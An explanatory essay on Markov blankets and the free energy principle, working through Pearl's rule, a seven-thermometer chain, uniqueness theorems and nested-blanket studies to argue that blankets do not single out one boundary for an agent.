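# Nested and multiple Markov blankets: why they do not single out one boundary for an agent

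## What is a Markov blanket, and how did it come to define an agent?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates what lies inside it from what lies outside it. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about either side by observing the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with networks of probabilities. From about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues used Markov blankets to mark the boundary between an organism and its world. In active inference, Friston's account of perception and action, a system's Markov blanket now defines the boundary of an agent.

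One system can pass this test at several scales at once. By this standard, a cell has a blanket, and so does the animal it belongs to and, on some accounts, the animal's group. For an AI system, the candidates include the trained model, a single run of it and the software that runs it. Whether the mathematics favours any of these boundaries depends on how it defines a blanket, and that definition starts with conditional independence.

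### Conditional independence

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one gives you no more information about the other. Pearl's example is a burglar alarm in Los Angeles, and *Directed graphical models* (Murphy, 2006) gives a version with numbers. A burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, John and Mary, phone the owner at work if they hear it. John phones 90% of the time when the alarm is ringing and 5% of the time when it isn't. For Mary the figures are 70% and 1%.

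If the owner has no other information, the chance that Mary calls on a given day is about 1.2%. If John has just called, it rises to about 4%, because his call is some evidence that the alarm is ringing. But if the owner checks the alarm remotely and sees that it is ringing, the chance that Mary calls is 70%, whether or not John has called. John's call mattered only as evidence about the alarm, and the owner now knows that the alarm is ringing. The usual phrase is that the alarm "screens off" one neighbour from the other.

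In symbols, $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ when

$$P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

for every combination of values in which $z$ has a probability above zero. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, treat this as a theory of relevance. A reasoning system that knows which facts are irrelevant, given what it already knows, can ignore them and work with local information. That was the original point of the whole apparatus, and it had nothing to do with organisms.

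### Pearl's rule

A Bayesian network is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows that run, informally, from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow runs from a parent to its child. In the alarm network, burglary and earthquake are the parents of the alarm, and the two phone calls are its children. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability that the variables take a particular set of values.

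Under Pearl's rule, a node's Markov blanket in such a diagram consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents.

Burglary shows why the last group is needed. It has no parents in this network and one child, the alarm. The alarm's other parent is earthquake, so the blanket of burglary is {alarm, earthquake}. Earthquakes neither cause burglaries nor result from them, but learning of one changes the probability of a burglary when the alarm is ringing. On Murphy's figures, a ringing alarm puts that probability at about 37%. If the owner then learns that there has been an earthquake, it drops to about 0.3%, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Statisticians call this explaining away. The alarm alone is therefore not a Markov blanket, since someone who knew about it could still learn about the burglary from the earthquake. Once the owner knows about both, the phone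 calls add no information about the burglary.

A short piece of algebra, which Murphy sets out, shows why the rule always works. Write the probability of everything as the product of all the tables, and ask how it varies with one node $X$ while every other node stays fixed. Only the tables that mention $X$ can make a difference. These are $X$'s own table, which involves its parents, and the tables of its children, which involve the children's other parents. Every other table cancels, leaving

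$$P(X \mid \text{all other nodes}) \propto P(X \mid \text{parents of } X) \prod_{Y} P(Y \mid \text{parents of } Y),$$

where $Y$ runs over the children of $X$. Nothing outside the blanket appears on the right-hand side.

The example that readers of the active inference literature are most likely to meet comes from Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*. They draw a graph of seven nodes and work out the blanket of node 5. Its parents are 2 and 3, its children are 6 and 7, and node 4 completes the set, so the blanket is {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Only node 1 remains outside, and

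$$P(5 \mid 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7) = P(5 \mid 2, 3, 4, 6, 7).$$

Node 1 might be strongly correlated with node 5 when the rest of the graph is unknown. It just has nothing to add once the other five values are in hand. (The caption puts node 4 among the "parents' children", which is a slip. A parent's other child is a sibling of node 5, and the shared parent already screens siblings off. Pearl's rule calls for the children's parents, so node 4 has to be a second parent of 6 or 7.)

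Pearl and colleagues point out that the rule yields a sufficient set, which need not be the smallest one. A Markov boundary is a blanket from which no variable can be removed without breaking the independence. Many authors, including Murphy in later notes, define a blanket as minimal in this sense. Whether there is only one such boundary is a separate question. An agent's inside is a collection of variables, so the rule must also be extended from single nodes to sets. In *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, Liu and Liu (2018) prove that, under an assumption they call local intersection, one can form a blanket for a set by combining the blankets of its nodes and removing the nodes themselves. For example, John's call and Mary's call each have the blanket {alarm}. Taken together as an inside, the two calls also have the blanket {alarm}, which separates them from burglary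 and earthquake.

Pearl used Markov blankets to reduce the computation needed for inference. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 18 hidden variables. Estimating one of them would otherwise mean averaging over the other 17, but using its blanket reduces that number to six.

### Surprisal and free energy

Friston's use of blankets also relies on surprisal, a second idea from statistics. The surprisal of an observation $s$ is the negative logarithm of its probability, $-\ln p(s)$, so improbable observations have high surprisal. The probability comes from a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes outside a system produce what the system senses.

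Surprisal is often impractical to calculate, because it requires a sum over every possible hidden cause. Variational free energy is the standard way round this. It replaces the exact answer with a provisional belief $q$ about the hidden causes $\psi$, and it equals

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D_{KL}\big[\,q(\psi)\,\|\,p(\psi \mid s)\,\big].$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief $q$ is from the correct posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would yield. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. Free energy is useful because we can compute it without knowing either term on the right.

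Bruineberg and colleagues use the example of knocking on a watermelon to find out if it is ripe, and some invented numbers can illustrate the formula. If half of all melons are ripe, and 80% of ripe melons and 20% of unripe ones sound hollow, then a hollow sound has a probability of 0.5 and a surprisal of 0.69. After hearing it, a shopper should believe the melon is 80% likely to be ripe. A shopper who stays at 50% has a divergence of 0.22 and a free energy of about 0.92. Moving to 80% lowers the free energy to 0.69, the minimum that changing the belief can achieve. To lower it further, the shopper has to act to get a less surprising observation.

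Active inference is built on this split. Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief, and action lowers it by changing what the system senses. According to the free energy principle, systems that persist can be described as keeping their sensory states unsurprising under an implicit model of their surroundings. For example, Kirchhoff and colleagues count a fish's physiology as a model of the water it swims in because the body embodies regularities of the water. The principle does not require a fish or a cell to explicitly calculate how surprising its sensory states are.

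### Inside, outside and the two halves of the boundary

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) brings together Markov blankets and free energy. It divides all the states of a system and its surroundings into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry it outward. The standard illustration is a cell. The table lists the direct influences that Friston's definitions mention and the ones that the partition forbids.

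| States | In a cell | Depend directly on | Cannot depend directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | The surroundings of the cell | Active states | Internal states |
| Sensory | The surface of the membrane | External and active states | Internal states |
| Active | Actin filaments, the protein fibres under the membrane | Internal and sensory states | External states |
| Internal | The contents of the cell | Sensory states | External states |

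Inside and outside therefore affect each other constantly, but only through the boundary. A chemical outside the cell changes the membrane, the membrane changes the chemistry inside, that chemistry moves the actin, and the moving actin changes the surroundings. Friston compares this circuit to the cycle of action and perception in animals. He also requires the pattern of dependencies to change slowly compared with the states themselves. He therefore says a candle flame has no blanket, because its surface loses gas molecules too fast for any pattern of interactions to survive.

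Pearl's networks contain no loops, but Friston's circuit is a loop. The usual fix is to give each variable a separate copy at each moment, so that the arrows run forward in time. A blanket can then mean two things. A snapshot blanket screens off inside from outside at a single instant, while a path blanket does so given the boundary's whole history. Friston's 2013 argument and much of what followed used the snapshot version. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (Da Costa, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Friston co-supervised, concludes that the path version is the right one. A conjecture, so far only partly proved, holds that sufficiently large and nonlinear systems with a path blanket also have a snapshot blanket. So the forbidden arrows in the table do not by themselves guarantee independence at every instant.

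### From blanket to agent

As defined so far, a blanket is only a pattern of dependence. In a 2013 paper, Friston tries to derive something that looks like purposeful behaviour from this pattern, using what he calls a heuristic proof.

Friston assumes that the system is ergodic, which means roughly that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. That value can be treated as the probability of finding the system in that state. He argues that the internal and active states of such a system tend on average to move towards the combinations the system occupies most often. Those combinations depend in part on the external states. The blanket prevents the external states from directly influencing the internal and active states, so these behave as if they had information about things they have no direct access to. Friston explains this by arguing that they respond to an average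 over the external states, each weighted by its probability given the blanket. That weighted average has the same form as a Bayesian belief about hidden causes. If each internal state is read as standing for such a belief, the internal and active states move in the direction that reduces variational free energy. Changes in the internal states then look like perception, and changes in the active states look like action that holds the system together.

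Friston concludes only that such a system "will appear to" maintain itself and to infer the causes of what it senses. He adds that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, and illustrates this with a particle simulation. Together, these claims imply that nearly everything that lasts will appear to perform some simple inference.

Kirchhoff and colleagues, including Friston, went further in 2018. They argued that everything with such a boundary can be treated as an agent, however simple, and that what it maximises is the evidence for its own existence. They accept that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam qualify, with the beam as the blanket, because each clock's motion carries information about the other's. To avoid calling the clocks autonomous, they describe this as "mere" active inference and reserve "adaptive" active inference for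 systems that can model the consequences of their own future actions and choose among them.

If, as that reservation implies, the difference between a clock and an organism lies in what the system can model, then the blanket isn't what makes the organism an agent in any demanding sense. Mathematical work has moved in a similar direction. Da Costa describes the free energy principle of a few years earlier as a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations, and sets out to find the necessary and sufficient conditions under which internal states can count as inferring external ones. Such conditions would be unnecessary if having a blanket were enough for inference. Still, the looser reading is the one that spread, and on that reading finding a blanket amounts to finding an agent.

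The choice of blanket therefore matters a lot, and the literature describes it in two ways. *Multiscale integration*, a paper on the boundaries of cognitive systems, presents the formalism as a principled account of what does and does not belong to a system. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes the blanket as something we use to "stipulatively individuate" a system, which suggests that the modeller has already decided what the system is. *Answering Schrödinger's question* gives as examples the surface of a cell, the sensory surfaces of an animal and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web" around a particular province. The phrase "carefully chosen" suggests that the web boundary depends partly on the modeller's choice.

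Even in the alarm network, the blanket depends on which variables are chosen as the inside. If burglary is inside, the blanket is the alarm and the earthquake, and the phone calls are outside. If the phone calls are inside, the blanket is the alarm alone, and burglary and earthquake are outside. Both answers are correct, and Pearl's rule gives no reason to prefer either, because it defines a boundary only for an inside that has already been chosen. This did not limit Pearl, since the person using the network knew which variable they were asking about. But when the question is where an agent ends, what counts as inside is itself in dispute.

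## How can one system have many blankets at once?

Pearl's rule doesn't specify which variables form the inside, so one system can have many blankets. The insides can be nested, with one containing another, or they can overlap, sharing only some of their variables. Adding unnecessary variables to a blanket also produces another blanket for the same inside. Coarse-graining, which replaces many fine-grained variables with a few summary ones, can produce blankets that did not exist at the finer scale.

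Padding a blanket with extra variables is harmless, because one can always remove them. Nesting, overlap and coarse-graining do make it hard to say where an agent ends. A system of seven variables can show most of this and is small enough to count every case.

### A chain of seven variables

In this example, seven thermometers numbered 1 to 7 are spaced along a metal rod, and each reading is directly linked only to the readings beside it. We assume that the readings at one instant follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, scaled so that each has a variance of 1, and that neighbours correlate at 0.8. Correlations multiply along such a chain, so every reading carries some information about every other. Readings 1 and 3 correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and readings 1 and 7, at the two ends, correlate at about 0.26.

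Once we know variable 2, however, variable 3 has nothing to add about variable 1. Uhler (2017), in *Gaussian Graphical Models*, gives the formula for the covariance that remains between Gaussian variables after fixing others. With variances of 1, covariances equal correlations, so

$$\Sigma_{13 \mid 2} = \Sigma_{13} - \frac{\Sigma_{12}\,\Sigma_{23}}{\Sigma_{22}} = 0.64 - \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{1} = 0.$$

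For Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so variable 2 screens off variable 1 from variables 3 to 7. The Markov boundary of {1} is therefore {2}.

Each of the variables 3 to 7 can be added to {2} as padding or left out, so {1} has 2⁵ = 32 blankets. (One of them, {2, …, 7}, leaves nothing outside.) *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) includes a proof of the general rule that if a target has only one boundary, its blankets are exactly the sets that contain that boundary. Writers on the free energy principle often ignore the distinction between blankets and boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), for example, has a footnote explaining that it uses the two terms interchangeably. Little is lost by this, and the counts below are of boundaries unless padding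 is mentioned.

### Nested and overlapping insides

As the inside grows, its boundary shifts. The boundary of {1, 2} is {3}, the boundary of {1, 2, 3} is {4}, and so on up to {1, …, 5}, whose boundary is {6}, leaving only variable 7 outside. Liu and Liu's rule for combining the blankets of single variables gives the same boundaries.

That makes five nested insides, each with a different boundary. All five boundaries are exact, since conditioning on any one of them leaves zero covariance between its inside and outside. We therefore can't rank them by how well they screen off the inside from the outside.

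The test also treats the two sides alike. Variable 2 separates {1} and {3, …, 7} from each other, so someone who suspects that one side contains an agent needs some other reason for saying which side it is.

Nested insides fit within one another like Russian dolls, but two insides can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} share 4, and their boundaries are {1, 5} and {3, 7} respectively.

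| Variable | If the inside is {2, 3, 4} | If the inside is {4, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boundary | Outside |
| 2 | Inside | Outside |
| 3 | Inside | Boundary |
| 4 | Inside | Inside |
| 5 | Boundary | Inside |
| 6 | Outside | Inside |
| 7 | Outside | Boundary |

Both insides contain variable 4, the only variable with the same role in both columns. Neither inside contains the other, and each lies partly in the other's boundary. If having a boundary were enough to make something an agent, these would be two agents that share a part, and part of each would belong to the other's boundary. Some theorists accept this sort of overlap in living things. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency in organisms, replaces the single blanket around an organism with a "heterarchy of nested, partially overlapping blankets" for its component processes.

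### Counting the possibilities

Seven variables form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty sets that could serve as an inside. Of these, 70 have a boundary that leaves at least one variable outside it.

The other 57 fail because each set and its neighbours, which form its boundary in the chain, together cover all seven variables and leave nothing to screen off. The set {2, 4, 6} fails this way even though it has only three members, because its neighbours are 1, 3, 5 and 7. No set of one or two variables can fail, since each variable covers at most itself and two neighbours, so two variables cover at most six of the seven.

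Many of the 70 would make odd agents. For example, {1, 7} passes, with {2, 6} as its boundary, although it consists of only the two ends of the rod. The definition doesn't require an inside to be connected. One could reasonably add that requirement and allow only unbroken runs such as {3, 4, 5}. The chain has 28 runs, and 24 of them pass. The four that fail are {1, …, 7}, {1, …, 6}, {2, …, 7} and {2, …, 6}.

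Requiring an unbroken inside removes about two-thirds of the candidates but still leaves 24 runs. Variable 4, in the middle, is inside 12 of them, in the boundary of six and outside the other six. Whether it is part of the agent therefore depends on which run is chosen as the agent's inside.

If we also count padded blankets, the number rises to 322 ways to divide the chain into an inside, a blanket and an outside, with at least one variable in each part.

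The problem gets worse in longer chains. With 20 variables there are about 1.05 million possible insides, and roughly 891,000 of them (85%, compared with 55% for seven variables) leave something outside their boundary. There are so many because the connections are sparse. If every variable were directly linked to every other, the neighbours of any inside would be all the remaining variables, and nothing would be left outside. Friston's argument that blankets are almost inevitable relies on the same kind of sparseness, because it assumes forces that act only over short distances. The conditions that make it easy to find one blanket therefore tend to make it easy to find many.

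### Reading the blankets from a matrix

For Gaussian variables, all of these boundaries are visible in one table of numbers. The covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of variables, and in the chain none of its entries is zero. Its inverse, the precision matrix, is mostly zeros:

$$K = \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}
1 & -0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
-0.8 & 1.64 & -0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
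0 & -0.8 & 1.64 & -0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & -0.8 & 1.64 & -0.8 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & -0.8 & 1.64 & -0.8 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -0.8 & 1.64 & -0.8\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -0.8 & 1
\end{pmatrix}$$

Uhler proves that the entry for two variables is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. The zero in row 1, column 3 therefore means that the first and third variables are independent given the rest, as the earlier calculation showed.

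A variable that is not in a set belongs to the set's boundary if its column has a non-zero entry in any member's row. If its column has only zeros in those rows, it belongs to the outside. For {2, 3, 4}, column 1 has a non-zero entry in row 2 and column 5 has one in row 4, while columns 6 and 7 have only zeros in rows 2, 3 and 4. The boundary is therefore {1, 5}, as before.

The matrix contains all 70 boundaries at once, and nothing in it marks certain rows as the right ones to start from. Statisticians who use this method pick the rows themselves. Kaufmann, Parbhoo and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Markov Blanket Estimation*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know how a few clinical factors depend on thousands of genetic markers. Their algorithm puts the clinical factors, called "query variables", in the top left corner of the matrix and estimates the block that connects them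 to everything else. It is fast because it doesn't have to work out how the genetic markers relate to one another. In one test, they chose ten variables from a network of 100 as the query.

In real data, unlike in the chain, estimated entries are hardly ever exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small an entry must be before it counts as a missing link. Kaufmann and colleagues use a prior that favours entries close to zero, then apply an 85% credibility threshold to decide which links to keep. A different threshold could produce a different boundary for the same query.

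### New blankets at a coarser scale

So far the list of variables has stayed fixed. Coarse-graining changes the list, and a blanket can appear that had no counterpart before.

Suppose two rooms, each with two thermometers, affect each other's temperature only through a corridor that joins them. All four thermometers share a power supply, and when it fluctuates, one reading in each room rises and the other falls by the same amount. The corridor's temperature does not screen off one room's readings from the other's, because the gap between the two readings in one room can be used to infer the gap in the other. If we average the two readings in each room, the fluctuation cancels out. The corridor's temperature then screens off one average from the other, so the averages have a blanket that the individual readings lacked.

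Averaging variables can also break a blanket. In the seven-variable chain, variables 3 and 4 together screen off {1, 2} from {5, 6}. Suppose we replace each of these three pairs with its average. The first and third averages correlate at 0.46, and a correlation of about −0.12 remains once we fix the middle average, so the middle average does not fully screen off the other two from each other. The value of variable 3 separated {1, 2} from the rest, and the average of 3 and 4 does not determine that value.

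In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020) turn coarse-graining into a procedure that one can repeat, and apply it to brain scans. They start with a matrix that estimates how strongly each state of the brain influences the rate of change of the others. They use it to pick a densely connected state to be internal, then find that state's blanket using Pearl's rule. They call the internal state and its blanket together a particle. They repeat this with the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle.

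The next step moves up a scale. It discards the internal states, since particles influence each other only through their blankets. It then summarises each particle's blanket states with a few slowly changing patterns, discarding the patterns that die away quickly. The slow patterns become the variables at the new scale and the procedure repeats, so the blankets at each level are built from the blankets at the level below.

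The data came from one person who spent much of the session watching moving dots. The analysis began with 1,024 small patches of brain, each summarised by a single number. The first round grouped these into 57 particles. The second produced five, each roughly the size of a brain lobe, and the third produced one. The largest groupings changed most slowly, typically over about ten seconds, compared with one second for the original patches.

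This shows that one recording can yield blankets at several scales. It is weaker evidence that the brain has these particular blankets, because the result depends on how many internal states the analysts specified for each particle, their decision to rule out connections longer than 32 millimetres, and the cut-off they set for discarding fast patterns. Friston and colleagues had hoped to offer a general method for dividing up brain data, but report that the theoretical foundations and the uniqueness of the partition "proved too involved", and present the work as a case study instead.

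The single particle at the top consists of eight internal states and 24 sensory states, which are all 32 of the variables at that scale. This leaves no variables outside the particle, so it would count as a failure by the rule used for the chain. A brain does have surroundings, but the analysis did not include them as variables.

Coarse-graining can also combine agents. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which a group of interacting agents has a collective blanket. The parts of each agent's blanket that face other members become internal states of the group, and only the parts that face outward remain as the group's boundary.

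### One boundary for each target

Although a system can have many Markov blankets, by a uniqueness theorem any chosen target has exactly one Markov boundary under a fairly mild condition.

The condition is that the distribution is strictly positive, which means that no combination of values is impossible. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, explains how this leads to uniqueness. Strict positivity guarantees something called the intersection property. Writing $\perp$ for "is independent of", the property holds when, for any separate sets of variables $T$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$,

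$$T \perp X \mid Y, Z \quad\text{and}\quad T \perp Y \mid X, Z \quad\text{together imply}\quad T \perp (X, Y) \mid Z.$$

In words, if $X$ adds nothing about the target once we know $Y$, and $Y$ adds nothing once we know $X$, then $X$ and $Y$ together add nothing to what $Z$ already provides.

The intersection property implies that a target has only one boundary. If it had two, the variables common to both would also form a blanket. Since a boundary contains no smaller blanket, each one must consist of just the common variables, so the two are the same set.

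Strict positivity is sufficient but, as Boege notes, stronger than necessary. Gaussian distributions satisfy it whenever the covariance matrix has an inverse, so it holds for the chain. The theorem also covers targets with several variables. Liu and Liu prove that any set of variables has a unique boundary as long as no two groups of outside variables carry interchangeable information about it.

The theorem shows that each target $T$ has one boundary, not that the system as a whole has one true boundary. It takes $T$ as given and holds for every possible $T$. In the chain, {1} has one boundary, {1, 2} has one boundary, and so on for all 127 choices. The theorem therefore removes the ambiguity from padding but does not choose among nested or overlapping insides.

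The boundary also depends on which variables are included. *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) defines a boundary relative to a chosen subset of the variables, and its uniqueness result applies separately to each subset. Without a thermometer at position 2, the boundary of {1} would be {3}, and that boundary would also be unique. Coarse-graining changes the set of variables more drastically, so the theorem applies separately at each scale and does not determine which scale to use.

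### When even that uniqueness fails

Strict positivity rules out deterministic relations, where one variable fixes the value of another. Without it, a single target can have several minimal boundaries.

Suppose thermometer 2 has two displays, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and we list them as separate variables. Either display screens off variable 1 from the rest of the chain, and if a blanket contains only one of them, removing it breaks the screening. So {1} now has two boundaries, one containing the Celsius display and the other the Fahrenheit display. The intersection property fails because each display adds nothing about variable 1 once we know the other, yet together they give a lot of information about it. The covariance matrix also no longer has an inverse, so there is no precision matrix to read.

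Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, simulate the same situation. Their target depends on three binary variables, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, which form its only boundary. When they make $X_4$ an exact copy of $X_2$, the set {$X_1$, $X_3$, $X_4$} becomes a second boundary.

Two variables can be interchangeable in a boundary without being exact copies. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, give an example in which neither variable determines the other. In the version that Liu and Liu describe, a variable $A$ can be 1, 2 or 3 and influences a target $C$, but the values 1 and 2 have the same effect on $C$. Another variable, $B$, does not determine the value of $A$ but always indicates whether it is 3. Only that distinction matters to $C$, so the boundary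 of $C$ can contain either $A$ or $B$. In a larger simulation by Statnikov and Aliferis, the target had 72 boundaries.

*Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) describes distributions with several boundaries as common in practical data analysis. Wang and Wang mention breast cancer research, where different sets of genes predict survival almost equally well.

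Wang and Wang show that the joint distribution alone is not enough to choose between a target's boundaries by comparing how strongly their variables influence the target. They list four conditions that a sensible measure of causal strength should meet, for instance that a tiny change in the distribution should not make the measured strength jump. They prove that no measure can meet all four for a variable that belongs to some of the target's boundaries but not to others.

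Wang and Wang prove that any of the boundaries can be made the only one by adding a small amount of noise to every variable outside it. Which boundary becomes unique therefore depends on where the noise is added. If the Fahrenheit display flickers slightly, the Celsius display becomes the unique boundary, and if the Celsius display flickers instead, the Fahrenheit display does.

The same thing can affect where a physical boundary seems to lie. Suppose a sensor sends its reading down a wire to a controller. If the wire is perfect, the reading at the sensor and the signal at the far end are copies, so the controller's sensory boundary can sit at either end. If the wire adds any noise, the signal at the controller's end screens off the sensor, but the sensor's reading no longer screens off that signal, so the boundary has to be at the controller's end, however long the wire is.

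## Why do free-energy theorists find agents in cells, organisms and groups?

Many free-energy theorists see it as a strength that so many sets of variables pass the test for a Markov blanket, though this is awkward if an agent is supposed to have one boundary. They think living things consist of systems inside systems, so a good formalism should give a boundary at every level. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe life as "Markov blankets of Markov blankets", ranging from DNA and organelles up to organisms and their physical and social surroundings.

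### Blankets made of blankets

Cells make up tissues, tissues make up organs, and organs make up organisms. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that each of these has its own blanket. They reason that if we can tell something apart from its neighbours, it exists as a thing, and anything that exists as a thing has a blanket. They call a blanket around a collection of such systems an ensemble Markov blanket. The collection's internal, sensory and active states are themselves smaller systems with blankets.

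This argument assumes the parts that anatomy has already identified. If we count the liver as a thing, the argument implies that it has a blanket. But we can't use the argument to determine whether an unfamiliar cluster of cells is one thing or several, which is what we would want a blanket for.

Kirchhoff and colleagues add a condition that would exclude arbitrary groupings. They say it only makes sense to talk of an ensemble blanket when the collective behaviour of the parts feeds back on the parts, so that the whole minimises free energy. The idea comes from synergetics, the physicist Hermann Haken's theory of how order forms in systems with many parts. Fast activity at a small scale produces a slower pattern at a large scale, which then constrains the fast activity. For example, when a theatre audience starts clapping in unison, the rhythm consists of individual claps, but people tend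 to follow it once it exists, and it changes more slowly than their hands move.

This condition would rule out the set {1, 7} in the thermometer chain, because the two ends of the rod have no joint rhythm that constrains either one. It still admits things that are not alive, such as the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that oscillates and forms moving waves of colour. Kirchhoff and colleagues use this reaction as their example of a large-scale pattern constraining its parts.

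On their account, an organism's boundary doesn't have to follow its skin either. The water boatman is an insect that breathes underwater by trapping air bubbles with tiny hairs on its abdomen. Oxygen from the water replaces what the insect uses, so the bubbles can last a long time. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that the bubbles belong to the insect's blanket, because without them it could not keep its free energy low. (They also discuss the caterpillar, which has a succession of different blankets on its way to becoming a butterfly.)

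The insect's need for the bubbles is a weak reason to count them as part of its boundary. The insect also needs the oxygen in the pond, and nobody puts the whole pond in its blanket. A better reason is that the bubbles lie between the insect and the water, but this still allows two boundaries. If the insect's body is the inside, the air is part of the blanket. If the insect and its air are the inside, the blanket is the surface where the air meets the water. Kirchhoff and colleagues' wording fits both, since they describe the insect's internal states as including parts of its environment and then place the bubbles in the blanket.

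### Simulating a blanket of cells

Kirchhoff and colleagues concede that their paper does not show that nested blankets can form by themselves. Palacios, Razi and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to show this in a companion paper, *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020). They simulated 16 identical cells that move around on a flat surface and release chemical signals that fade with distance. Each cell already has its own blanket, and the team wanted to see whether the cells would form a larger one.

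A cell can play one of three roles in the larger structure, and each role has its own signal. Each cell starts without a settled role and infers one from what it senses, using a built-in table of what a cell in each role should release and detect.

| Role | Signal it should release | Signals it should detect from other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal | Internal and active |
| Active | Active | Internal, active and sensory |
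| Sensory | Sensory | Active and sensory |

The table specifies a Markov blanket, because internal and sensory cells expect to detect nothing from each other, so any influence between them should pass through the active cells. This is stricter than Friston's usual scheme, in which sensory states act directly on internal ones.

Each cell compares the signals it detects with the ones it expects and adjusts its estimate of its own role. It then moves and releases signals in ways that reduce the mismatch. A cell that infers it is active starts to signal like an active cell, which gives its neighbours new evidence about their own roles.

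The cells settled into a pattern with one internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues count the number of cells in each role and their positions as emergent, because they had specified neither. Small random changes to the starting positions made no difference, but changing how quickly the signals fade or how easily the cells move altered the pattern and could produce more than one internal cell. If the cells started too far from their final arrangement, a boundary sometimes failed to form.

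The second simulation added a level, with 256 cells grouped into 16 ensembles of 16. Each cell now had to infer both its own role within its ensemble and its ensemble's role within the whole. The same table governed both levels. An ensemble's signal to the other ensembles was the average of what its cells released. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated the individual cells of only one ensemble and assumed that the other 15 behaved the same way on average.

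Blankets formed at both levels. In the ensemble simulated in full, the cells began to take on different local roles after the first time step. They took much longer to agree on the ensemble's role in the whole, and some remained uncertain until the last step. This matches the idea that fast small-scale dynamics occur within slow large-scale ones.

In both simulations, the cells' arrangement emerged, but every cell started with the three roles, the rule that two of them do not communicate, and the expectation of belonging to a larger blanket. In the second simulation, Palacios and colleagues also decided in advance which cells belonged to which ensemble. They openly describe the built-in expectations as "carefully crafted", attribute them to natural selection, and deny that nesting emerges in every coupled system or even in every group that minimises free energy. They claim only that nesting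 can emerge if the parts have the right sort of generative model.

Palacios and colleagues use the layout and the short range of the signals to infer that the inside and the surface are independent. In their equations for the first simulation, however, a signal fades without ever reaching zero, so the central cell still slightly affects the outer ones and the separation is only approximate. The simulated world also consists entirely of the cells, with nothing beyond the sensory ones, so this boundary would not count under the rule used for the thermometer chain.

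Palacios and colleagues also say their account implies the "absence of a privileged point of view". Each level is the large scale for the level below it and the small scale for the level above. They don't treat any level as the real location of the system, so their theory gives no reason to call the cell the agent rather than the ensemble, or the reverse.

### From brain tissue to dinner parties

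The simulations were designed to have these levels. In the brain study, Friston and colleagues looked for them in recorded data, using the repeated coarse-graining that Friston had set out in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019).

Friston and colleagues also measured how much larger and slower the particles became from one level to the next. The typical size grew by a factor of 2.13 and the typical timescale by a factor of 2.37. Time therefore grows slightly faster than size:

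$$\text{time} \propto \text{size}^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln 2.37}{\ln 2.13} \approx 1.14.$$

Some slowing was inevitable because the procedure discards fast patterns at every step. The slowing also isn't specific to blankets. Friston and colleagues compare their exponent with a value of 1.47 that researchers obtained from mouse brains simply by averaging over blocks of tissue.

The particles towards the back of the brain also had faster rhythms than those towards the front, which agrees with earlier theory and measurements. The procedure did not guarantee this pattern, so it is better evidence that the particles reflect something real about the brain.

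They then extended the trend far beyond the brain. It predicts a timescale of about six minutes at a size of 76 centimetres, and they suggest a visit to the doctor as an example. It predicts about three hours at 15.5 metres, like a dinner party for six, and about four days at 310 metres, like an international scientific conference.

Friston and colleagues did not collect data on any of these events or look for their Markov blankets. On the fitted line, the four levels they measured range from about 4 to 37 millimetres, so the conference is more than 8,000 times the size of the largest. The examples show that some gatherings roughly fit the trend in size and duration, but others don't. A football crowd, for instance, takes up about as much space as the conference but disperses the same day.

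### Is a group an agent or a collection of agents?

According to *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026), most active inference studies of groups model many interacting agents, and fewer treat the collective itself as a single agent. A group can solve a problem under either description, so its success doesn't show which description is right.

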